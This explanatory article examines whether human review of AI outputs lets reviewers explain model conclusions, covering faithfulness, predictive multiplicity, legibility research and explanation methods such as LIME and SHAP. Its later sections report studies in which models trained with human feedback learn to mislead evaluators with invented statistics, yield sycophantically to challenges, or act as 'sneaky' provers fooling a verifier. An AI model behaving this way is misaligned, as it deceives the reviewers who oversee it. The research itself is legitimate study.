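# Human review of AI outputs and whether reviewers can explain why a model reached its conclusion

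## The claim that review makes AI outputs explainable

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces, before or after an organisation acts on it. Organisations use these systems to assess benefit claims, suggest diagnoses, sort job applications and approve credit. Human review is also called "human oversight" or, mostly in business writing, "human-in-the-loop" (HITL). *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in.

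People usually recommend human review of AI outputs because it catches errors and keeps someone responsible. Many of them also say it makes the outputs easier to interpret and explain.

### Models, outputs and black boxes

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A lending model might turn the figures on a loan application into an estimated chance of default, while a language model turns a question into a passage of text. In older software, programmers wrote the rules that connected input to output. In machine learning, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns, as *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) explains. A lending model, for example, learns from past loans, each labeled by whether the borrower repaid. Training produces a large set of numbers, called parameters, which replace the written rules.

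A "black box" is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are obscure. The phrase is slightly misleading for AI, because anyone who holds the model can look at its parameters. But in a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple units, a scientist may know every parameter and still fail to match the units' activity to any recognisable feature of the data. Beisbart and Räz, drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, add that the computation has too many steps for a human to follow in a reasonable time. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. The paper also points out that a language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different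 answers.

A person can easily trace how some models work, such as a small decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions. Larger systems are harder to follow, and Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists still find it hard to work out why a particular input led to a particular output.

Reviewers, the people who check AI outputs, usually know the task, such as lending or radiology, but not machine learning.

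### Published versions of the claim

In *What is human-in-the-loop?*, a page IBM publishes for business readers, Stryker lists "transparency and explainability" as one of three main benefits, alongside accuracy and accountability. Stryker writes that human involvement helps mitigate the "black box" effect, in which the reasoning behind outputs is unclear. But the surrounding sentences describe a different benefit, that people catch errors before they do harm and practitioners identify and reduce risks. The closest thing to an explanation is the audit trail Stryker describes under accountability, which records why someone overturned a decision.

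Bertagnoli's *What Is Human in the Loop (HITL) in Machine Learning?*, an article on the technology site Built In, says that human oversight gives "a clearer view of how and why algorithms make decisions". *Human-in-the-Loop AI (HITL)*, a guide by the software vendor Parseur, says that "HITL makes AI more explainable" and links the gain to people who validate or approve outputs. Another vendor, WitnessAI, writes that the practice lets people assess and explain how outputs came about, even in deep learning and generative models. The executive-education provider Duke CE recommends making humans part of the system to promote explainability, and names financial services among the industries that need it. EBSCO's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, a reference entry for libraries, makes a weaker claim, recommending the approach for situations that require transparency.

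In these texts, "human in the loop" covers people in many different roles. Bertagnoli counts four stages at which humans take part: training, testing, deployment and monitoring. Stryker includes the workers who label training data. An engineer who spends months testing a model on unusual cases may well learn something about how it behaves. A general statement about "human oversight" can therefore be true of that engineer but not of an employee reviewing a single refused application.

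Ge Wang, who builds musical instruments and software at Stanford, makes a version of this claim about system design in Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019). Wang promises significant gains in transparency because each step with human interaction "demands the system be designed to be understood by humans". If a person has to act halfway through a process, the designer must show that person something intelligible to act on. In Wang's argument, then, the understanding comes from the designer, because the user couldn't take part without it. One of Wang's examples is a program by Nick Bryan, a former doctoral student, that separates the instruments in a recording. The user draws on a picture of the sound to mark roughly where, say, the bass is, listens to the result, and draws again. Wang contrasts this with a "Big Red Button", a system that delivers answers and hides the process. Bryan's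 user gets many turns and hears the effect of each one, while a reviewer of finished outputs may get a single turn at the end.

Other people who work on AI governance argue that review depends on explainability, so reviewers need an explanation before they start. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, the magazine and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts in 2025 to respond to the statement that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, and 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Linda Leopold of H&M Group argued that oversight "actually relies on" explainability, and Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank argued that the human becomes a rubber stamp without insight into how a system reaches its conclusions. The experts were asked whether review can replace explanation, not whether it can produce it, so the result doesn't directly contradict IBM's page. Among the dissenters,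 Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", and Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that where explanation isn't possible, people have to rely on strong oversight and domain expertise. In practice, the EDPS sides with the majority, because it wants systems to give their operators a clear rationale and a confidence score so that they can judge whether the logic is sound.

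### Three questions inside "why"

Sources disagree about what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. The US standards institute NIST reverses the terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), using "explainability" for how and "interpretability" for why, including what the output means to the user. Beisbart and Räz report that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction, and suggest treating the two words as synonyms. Asking which question somebody wants answered is more useful than relying on either term.

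In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan. A model trained on the bank's past loans estimates a 14% chance that she will default, and the bank's software provisionally refuses anyone above 10%. A bank employee opens the file and sees the score and one line of explanation, "debt high relative to income". The employee checks this against her payslips and statements, finds that her repayments do take up a large part of her salary, and confirms the refusal. The applicant then phones the bank to ask why she was refused.

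She may be asking why the bank thinks she is a poor risk. The answer to that is a justification, meaning reasons why the output is correct, and the employee can give one from the payslips alone. The justification would be just as good if the 14% had come from a colleague's guess instead of the model.

Or she may be asking why the model produced 14% for her when it gave her neighbour 6%. Answering that requires a causal explanation, an account of which inputs led to the score and through which learned parameters. Her payslips can't provide one because they contain no information about the model. One form of causal explanation is the counterfactual, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example in which a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Whether that is true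 depends on what the model does with the higher figure.

The bank also has reasons for acting on a 14% score, and these make up the decision rationale. Losses above the 10% cutoff may outweigh the interest, or the employee may have had authority to make an exception and seen no reason to.

A small change to the case can alter one of the three answers and leave another as it was. If the bank replaces its model with another that also gives her 14% but relies on different inputs, the causal explanation changes, but the justification and the rationale do not. If the bank instead raises its limit to 15%, she gets the loan, though nothing about her or the model has changed. If a clerk left a digit off her salary, the case for calling her a poor risk fails, but the causal explanation still holds because the model did respond to the wrong figure.

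People easily switch between these questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability with a causal question, why the model recommended accepting an application, but soon afterwards write that explaining a complex model takes "reasoning and justification" for its decisions. In Stryker's audit trail of overturned decisions, the rationale is the reviewer's reasons for departing from the model. Answering one question when the word "why" suggests another isn't always a mistake. Beisbart and Räz argue that people affected by a decision, whatever the law entitles them to, want the reasons that justify it more than a scientific explanation. They add that giving those reasons still takes some explanation of how the decision arose, so the questions are distinct but not wholly independent.

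### Faithful and plausible explanations

The line on the employee's screen, "debt high relative to income", is presented as a causal explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that researchers often confuse the two.

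Suppose the bank's engineers change the debt figure in the application and the score barely moves. Then they change how long the woman has lived at her address, and the score falls from 14% to 7%. The reason shown on the screen was plausible but unfaithful, because it did not reflect how the model produced the score. The employee correctly confirmed from the documents that her debts are high, but nothing in the documents could have shown that they had little effect on the score.

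An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the screen had read "short time at current address", the explanation would have been faithful, but an experienced lender might have taken it for a software fault. Some explanations are both faithful and plausible, which is what people want.

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful without anyone intending to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote. A bank could train such a component on its lending officers' old refusal letters. It would write about debt and income because the officers did, whatever the scoring model was doing. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's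 reasoning. Language models that explain their own answers raise a similar worry. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback, which uses people's preferences among answers to steer the model, could make these explanations less faithful. It also finds that most evaluations of them look at plausibility.

Whether an explanation is plausible depends on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. That understanding varies with knowledge and bias, so a veteran lender and a new recruit may disagree about whether the same explanation is plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is one of the explainer's incentives rather than a property of the explanation.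 People explain things to teach, assign blame, justify and persuade.

Faithfulness is harder to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge it by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They can delete the input that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, as the bank's engineers roughly did with the debt figure. They can check whether similar applicants with similar scores get similar explanations. If the explanation is itself a small model, they can count how often its decisions match the original model's. Each test relies on an assumption about what reasoning is, and Jacovi and Goldberg find the tests better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful.

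Even if reviewers do better work with an explanation than without one, the explanation may not show why the model reached its conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, although every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

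Since any explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and call instead for measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

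### From the model to the record

Several steps lead from the model's computation to the bank's file. The model computes the woman's score of 14%. A separate program, or the model itself if it is a language model, then produces an explanation, which leaves out most of the computation and may misdescribe the rest. The employee reads the explanation and forms an idea of what happened, drawing on information the model never had, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, and perhaps reading familiar lending reasons into a vague phrase. Experiments can test how well reviewers understand what they read. The decision also depends on the bank's limit and the employee's authority.

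Finally, someone records the explanation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers most of these steps. Its questions include whether users receive plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning for each decision, whether the institution records every override, and whether it can trace decisions to "the underlying grounds and justification used". In the loan case, the entry might read "Refused: debt high relative to income". An auditor reading this entry two years later can't tell whether the employee was describing the payslips, the model or the bank's lending policy.

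## What a reviewer learns from checking an output

In the simplest form of review, the software gives no explanation. The reviewer opens the case file, reads the output and approves, edits or rejects it. For a loan, the reviewer checks that the figures match the payslips, that the decision fits the bank's policy and that a sensible lender would agree with it. A reviewer who does this well can justify the decision, and sometimes catches an error such as a misread salary.

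The reviewer learns only one thing about the model itself, though, which is that this file led to this output. IBM's *What is black box AI?* gives the example of a résumé-screening model whose users see only the résumés and the assessments. If they spent a day reviewing those assessments, the kind of human involvement Stryker recommends, they would still see only résumés and assessments.

### Two loan models that usually agree

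Suppose the bank could install either of two models, equally accurate on its past loans. The income model refuses applicants who earn less than a set amount. The postcode model refuses applicants from districts where many past borrowers defaulted, whatever they earn. Since people on low incomes often live in those districts, the two models agree on 96% of files. The other 4% come from applicants such as a surgeon who lives in a poor district or a student who rents a room in a rich one. The bank installs one model without telling the reviewer which.

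A low earner from a high-default district applies for a loan, and the software refuses. The reviewer checks the payslips, sees that the income is too low and confirms the refusal. The low income justifies the refusal under either model. But if the applicant asks why the software refused, the reviewer will probably answer "income", which is wrong if the bank installed the postcode model.

Reading more files helps, but slowly. If files arrive at random, the two models have a 0.96 chance of agreeing on each one, so the chance that a sample of n files contains no disagreement is 0.96^n. That is about 44% for 20 files, 13% for 50 and 1.7% for 100. The reviewer needs to read 74 files to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. Reading each file more carefully does not change these odds, so a reviewer who spends an hour on each of 20 files still has a 44% chance of seeing nothing that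 could distinguish the two models.

Files on which the two models disagree aren't labelled as such, either. Suppose the bank uses the postcode model and it refuses the surgeon's application. The reviewer may overrule the refusal as a plain mistake, or look for a reason and find one, such as three recent applications for credit cards. The reviewer learns something about the model only by thinking to ask what an income rule and a postcode rule would each have decided. Even then, the refusal rules out only the income model. People from one district often use the same bank branch, so a model that relied on the branch might have refused the surgeon too.

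The bank's engineers could resubmit the surgeon's file with a different postcode, but approving or rejecting outputs doesn't include experiments of that kind.

### Predictive multiplicity

The bank's two models are an example of predictive multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate but decide some cases differently or for different reasons. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) formally defines the version with conflicting decisions. R(h) is the error rate of a model h, and h_best is the most accurate model available. A problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if another model h satisfies R(h) − R(h_best) ≤ ε, for some small tolerance ε, and gives a different answer from h_best on at least one case.

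The definition comes from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019), which also proposes two measures of the problem. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of cases on which any single competing model disagrees with the chosen one. "Ambiguity" is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with it. In the loan example, the discrepancy is 4% if the bank considers only these two models. If it considered a hundred equally accurate models, each might disagree with the installed one on a different 4% of applicants, so the ambiguity could be much larger than the discrepancy.

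Marx and colleagues reserve the term for conflicting predictions. They use an older name, the Rashomon effect, for models that make the same predictions but rely on different inputs. Their example is two models that classify every training example identically, although each relies mainly on a different input. A reviewer who checked every one of those training examples could not tell from the outputs which model had produced them. This is worse for the reviewer than the loan example, in which one file in 25 could have distinguished the models.

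Seeing a model's score as well as its decision narrows the possible explanations for how it reached that decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions in every case, yet one gives a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. A reviewer who sees only the yes or no cannot detect this difference. Seeing the 40.0% tells the reviewer a little more about the model, but many different calculations can produce that score.

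Multiplicity also adds a cause that nobody could find in a case file. If an equally accurate model would have approved the surgeon, the bank refused the application partly because it happened to choose this model. The reviewer may not know that the bank had a choice.

### Proofs that experts have checked

A loan reviewer learns little about the model from checking its output. Mathematics allows a far deeper check, so it can help show whether the shallowness of the loan check is the reason. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that an AI system had proved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns formulas, called polynomials, whose inputs are all zeros and ones. Roughly, it says that if such a formula is fairly simple and its value varies appreciably, then at least one input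 must have a noticeable influence on the result. The conjecture matters for quantum computing because it implies that a quantum computer can't usually answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof by running its own research software on an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof but gave two reasons for believing it: it had a certificate from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and human experts had gone over the argument and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an explanation of it for others.

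Those experts now know, step by step, why the conjecture is true, which is about as good a justification as anyone can have for a belief. They can't learn from the proof how the model came to write those steps, which ideas it tried and dropped, or why it settled on this route. Aaronson didn't even know how the work was divided between the model and the company's software. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a few details of the search, in which the system went through existing results, proposed approaches, checked intermediate reasoning, reached a full proof on the third day and then improved it twice. Anyone who wants to know about the search has to ask the people who ran the system or read its logs, because the search isn't part of the proof.

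A proof contains some clues about how it was found, since a system that uses an unusual technique must have found or invented it somehow. But readers have never been able to reconstruct much of a search from its result, even when a person did the searching. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimates that the mathematician Hao Huang's short proof of another old conjecture was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to grasp completely. Someone can learn the mathematics of Huang's argument in an afternoon and still know almost nothing about the years of failed attempts.

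Computer checking can also establish that an output is correct before any person understands why. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that some had Lean certificates but that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. She wrote that the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it cited earlier work without saying why. The following month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean code as 17.4 million lines, which would take a person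 about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleep.

A reviewer can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, because its validity doesn't depend on what produced it. A loan score comes with no proof that it is correct. A reviewer may find that an applicant's payslips justify a refusal, but if the model refused because of the postcode, it may refuse the next applicant for the same reason, even if their payslips support approval.

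### Edits and experience

Reviewers can edit outputs as well as approve or reject them. Suppose a language model drafts a letter to the applicant, and the reviewer replaces a sentence about "unstable employment" with one saying that the applicant changed jobs twice last year. The reviewer can fully explain the new sentence, including which page of the file it came from. The more the reviewer rewrites, the easier the final letter is to explain, because the reviewer's work replaces the model's. But why the model wrote "unstable employment" remains unknown, and the reviewer can at most justify the sentences they leave alone, not explain why the model wrote them.

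Some reviewers send a draft back with a question instead of rewriting it. If a reviewer asks "are you sure about the employment history?" and the model returns a new version, the reviewer can't tell whether the model found an error or simply yielded to the challenge. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that because people usually challenge answers that are wrong, training may teach a model to yield to any challenge, even a mistaken one. To address this, the paper proposes training models to keep their answers when they have good grounds for confidence, and designing challenges that separate factual corrections from preferences.

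Experience is a better argument for the claim. A reviewer who handles 2,000 loan files a year will see about 80 on which the income and postcode models disagree. If that reviewer keeps a tally and finds that the software refuses nearly every well-paid applicant from certain districts, they have learned something true and useful about the model that they could not have learned from a single review. They could use it to predict the next refusal, and researchers test whether people understand a model by asking them to make such predictions.

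But the reviewer has only learned a pattern, which can have several causes. The tally shows that refusals follow the district, but not whether the model uses the postcode, the branch or the length of time people stay at an address. Predictions based on the pattern will fail when these factors don't vary together. The reviewer also has to suspect the right thing before starting to count, and needs time to do the counting. After the bank updates the model, the old tally may no longer apply.

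### Training models on reviewers' feedback

Reviewers can also change how a model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, then adjust the original model so that its answers score well. If reviewers favour answers they can check, a model trained this way might learn to write answers that are easier to check.

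Something has to encourage a model to write solutions people can follow, because training it only for correct answers can make them harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for solving grade-school maths problems correctly. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

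As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the "prover", and a much smaller one, the "verifier", which estimates whether a solution is correct. They instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and rewarded it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled it, so the same trick stopped working and the sneaky prover had to find subtler ones.

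The team then recruited 75 people to judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they did as well with these solutions as with the model's original, easily readable ones, and the prover solved far more problems than it had at the start. However, its accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

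This is good evidence that pressure from a checker can make text easier for people to check, at least for simple maths with known answers. However, the feedback came from the small model, and people took the test only after training. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility, which they improved, from explainability. Legibility, in their terms, lets someone verify a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", while explainability gives an account of that reasoning, right or wrong. They add that a system can have either without the other.

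*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a later version of the method, which trains one model, the solver, only to get answers right and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in checkable form. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing. On a test of 1,024 maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call the translator "faithful", but mean only that its final answer matches the solver's. A reader checks a solution that the translator wrote after the solver had found the answer, and the steps in it may not be the ones that led the solver there.

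More accurate models aren't necessarily easier to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 passages of reasoning from 12 openly available models and gave small models increasingly long portions of each to see when they could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, ranked first. All the readers were small models, so the ranking could differ for human reviewers.

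Human feedback can also make a model harder to check, because people reward what looks right to them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to check a model's outputs. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Thirty-five people with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. People approved more outputs after the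 training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose in all three experiments.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

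The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. The programs they wrote were harder to read, and many faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. The students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

Later work casts doubt on how far these numbers reflect ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage text, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When they repeated one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model and full passages,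 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these accounted for most of the effect there.

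In a reply published with that version, Wen and colleagues defend the missing passages as realistic, because people short of time can't check every answer against a long document. If they are right, their experiment shows the effect of training a model on the verdicts of reviewers who don't read the document. People in the study approved more wrong answers from models trained this way. But when the reward model had access to the passage, the same kind of training made the answers more accurate, so the effect of training depends heavily on what the reviewers who supply the feedback can check.

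## Explanations computed from a predictive model

A reviewer who reads a loan file sees one input and one output. Explanation software can run the model on thousands of altered copies of the file and compare the results. Many of the reasons shown beside scores and risk flags come from such experiments. They are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them for an existing model.

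Two types of explanation are common. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The other type is the counterfactual, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan".

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but LIME assumes that a simple formula can imitate it for cases close to the one in question. For the woman whose loan application scored 14%, the software would take these steps:

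1. Describe her file as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as "high debt" and "short time at current address".
2. Make several thousand copies of the file, removing a random selection of components from each.
3. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give a copy more weight the more it resembles her real file.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few components to the scores.

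The weights in that sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on debt means that, among files similar to hers, those with high debt tended to get higher scores. In symbols, LIME's explanation is the g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g). Here f is the model, π_x measures how close each copy is to the case x, L measures the mismatch between g and f on those copies, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

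LIME can reveal flaws in a model that a reviewer would struggle to find by approving and rejecting outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model, despite its accuracy, relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

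LIME's inventors also describe its limits. If the model's scores vary sharply even among very similar files, no weighted sum will match them well. The choice of components also limits what LIME can explain. For images, it greys out patches, but no list of patches can explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint.

### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score (the base value).

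Suppose a model uses only debt and time at address, and its average score is 5%. With only the woman's debt filled in, the expected score is 8%. With only her time at address filled in, it is 10%, and with both it is 14%. If the software adds debt first, debt accounts for 3 percentage points and time at address for 6. If it adds time at address first, debt accounts for 4 points and time at address for 5. SHAP averages the two orders, giving debt 3.5 points and time at address 5.5, which add up to the 9-point gap between 5% and 14%.

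The general formula for input i is:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in the expected score when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

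A model with 20 inputs has more than a million such groups, so the software samples them. KernelSHAP, a widely used version, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights chosen to match the Shapley formula. The software also needs a way to treat an input as unknown, because most models can't run with an input missing. It usually fills the gap with values from other applicants, as if the inputs were independent. Some of the resulting files describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years, and the model's scores for them still count towards the explanation.

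### Heatmaps

For an image input, the software can show its attributions as a heatmap, or saliency map, that colours the most important pixels. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Calculating the gradient requires access to the inside of the network, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need only the outputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

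A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the model does with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two heatmaps of the same dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with £45,000. They find such statements by searching for an altered file x′ that gets the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real file x. The search minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term shrinks as the model's output f(x′) approaches the target y′, and the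 second measures the distance between the two files. The software gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then add these up. A £5,000 change in income therefore counts as small if incomes vary widely. With this measure, the search also tends to change only a few inputs. When they used a cruder measure on data about law students, which coded race as 0 or 1, the search proposed changing a student's race to 0.3.

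Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, search for sets of inputs that explain a model's decision. A set counts as an explanation if replacing all of its values with typical ones changes the decision and replacing only some of them does not. They found three such explanations for one refused loan applicant: the loan was larger than average, the applicant's income was lower than average, and both ends of their credit score range were lower than average. Each was true, but a reviewer shown only one may take it for the whole reason.

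A counterfactual of this kind is faithful in a narrow sense, because the software has run the model on the altered file and the decision changed. But its omissions can mislead. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. It also gives an applicant little help in contesting the refusal, because explanations like these can show only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*

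The search assumes that the same file always gets the same output, which is often untrue of language models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the search by replacing parts of a prompt with underscores and using a second model to check the answers for a characteristic such as toxicity. Because answers vary from run to run, the method measures how each replacement affects the chance of a toxic answer.

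### Two rules with the same Shapley values

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also give an example of what attributions leave out. In lending terms, a bank could use one of two rules. The "both" rule refuses applicants only if they have low income and high debt. The "either" rule refuses them if they have at least one of the two. Each rule refuses an applicant who has both, and the software explains the refusal by comparing her with a baseline applicant who has neither.

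If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the software calculates what each fault adds:

| Order in which the software adds the faults | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | Income 0, debt 1 | Income 1, debt 0 |
| Debt, then income | Income 1, debt 0 | Income 0, debt 1 |
| Shapley values (average) | Income 0.5, debt 0.5 | Income 0.5, debt 0.5 |

The reviewer sees two equal bars in both cases. If the applicant asks what to do, the reviewer might naturally answer, "Your income and your debt counted equally, so paying off the debt should get you the loan." This is correct under the "both" rule, but under the "either" rule she could spend two years paying off the debt and be refused again because of her income. A more cautious reviewer might tell her to fix both, which under the "both" rule would make her wait for a pay rise she doesn't need.

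The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct, but she can't use them to answer her question. She can use the counterfactuals, because under the "both" rule there are two, "lower debt" and "higher income", while under the "either" rule there is only one, which requires both changes. In philosophers' terms, each fault is necessary for the refusal under the "both" rule and sufficient under the "either" rule. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) recommends reporting these two properties directly, and quotes a complaint that no standard procedure turns Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour.

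Explaining a model's score instead of its decision can also mislead reviewers. In a related example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, three inputs have Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10 for a score of 22, and any score of at least 1 triggers the decision. The input with the value of 10 is the only one that never affects the decision. It adds nothing on its own, and when either of the others is present, the score has already reached the threshold. A reviewer who reported the input with the largest Shapley value as the reason for the decision would therefore be wrong.

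### Guessing what a change would do

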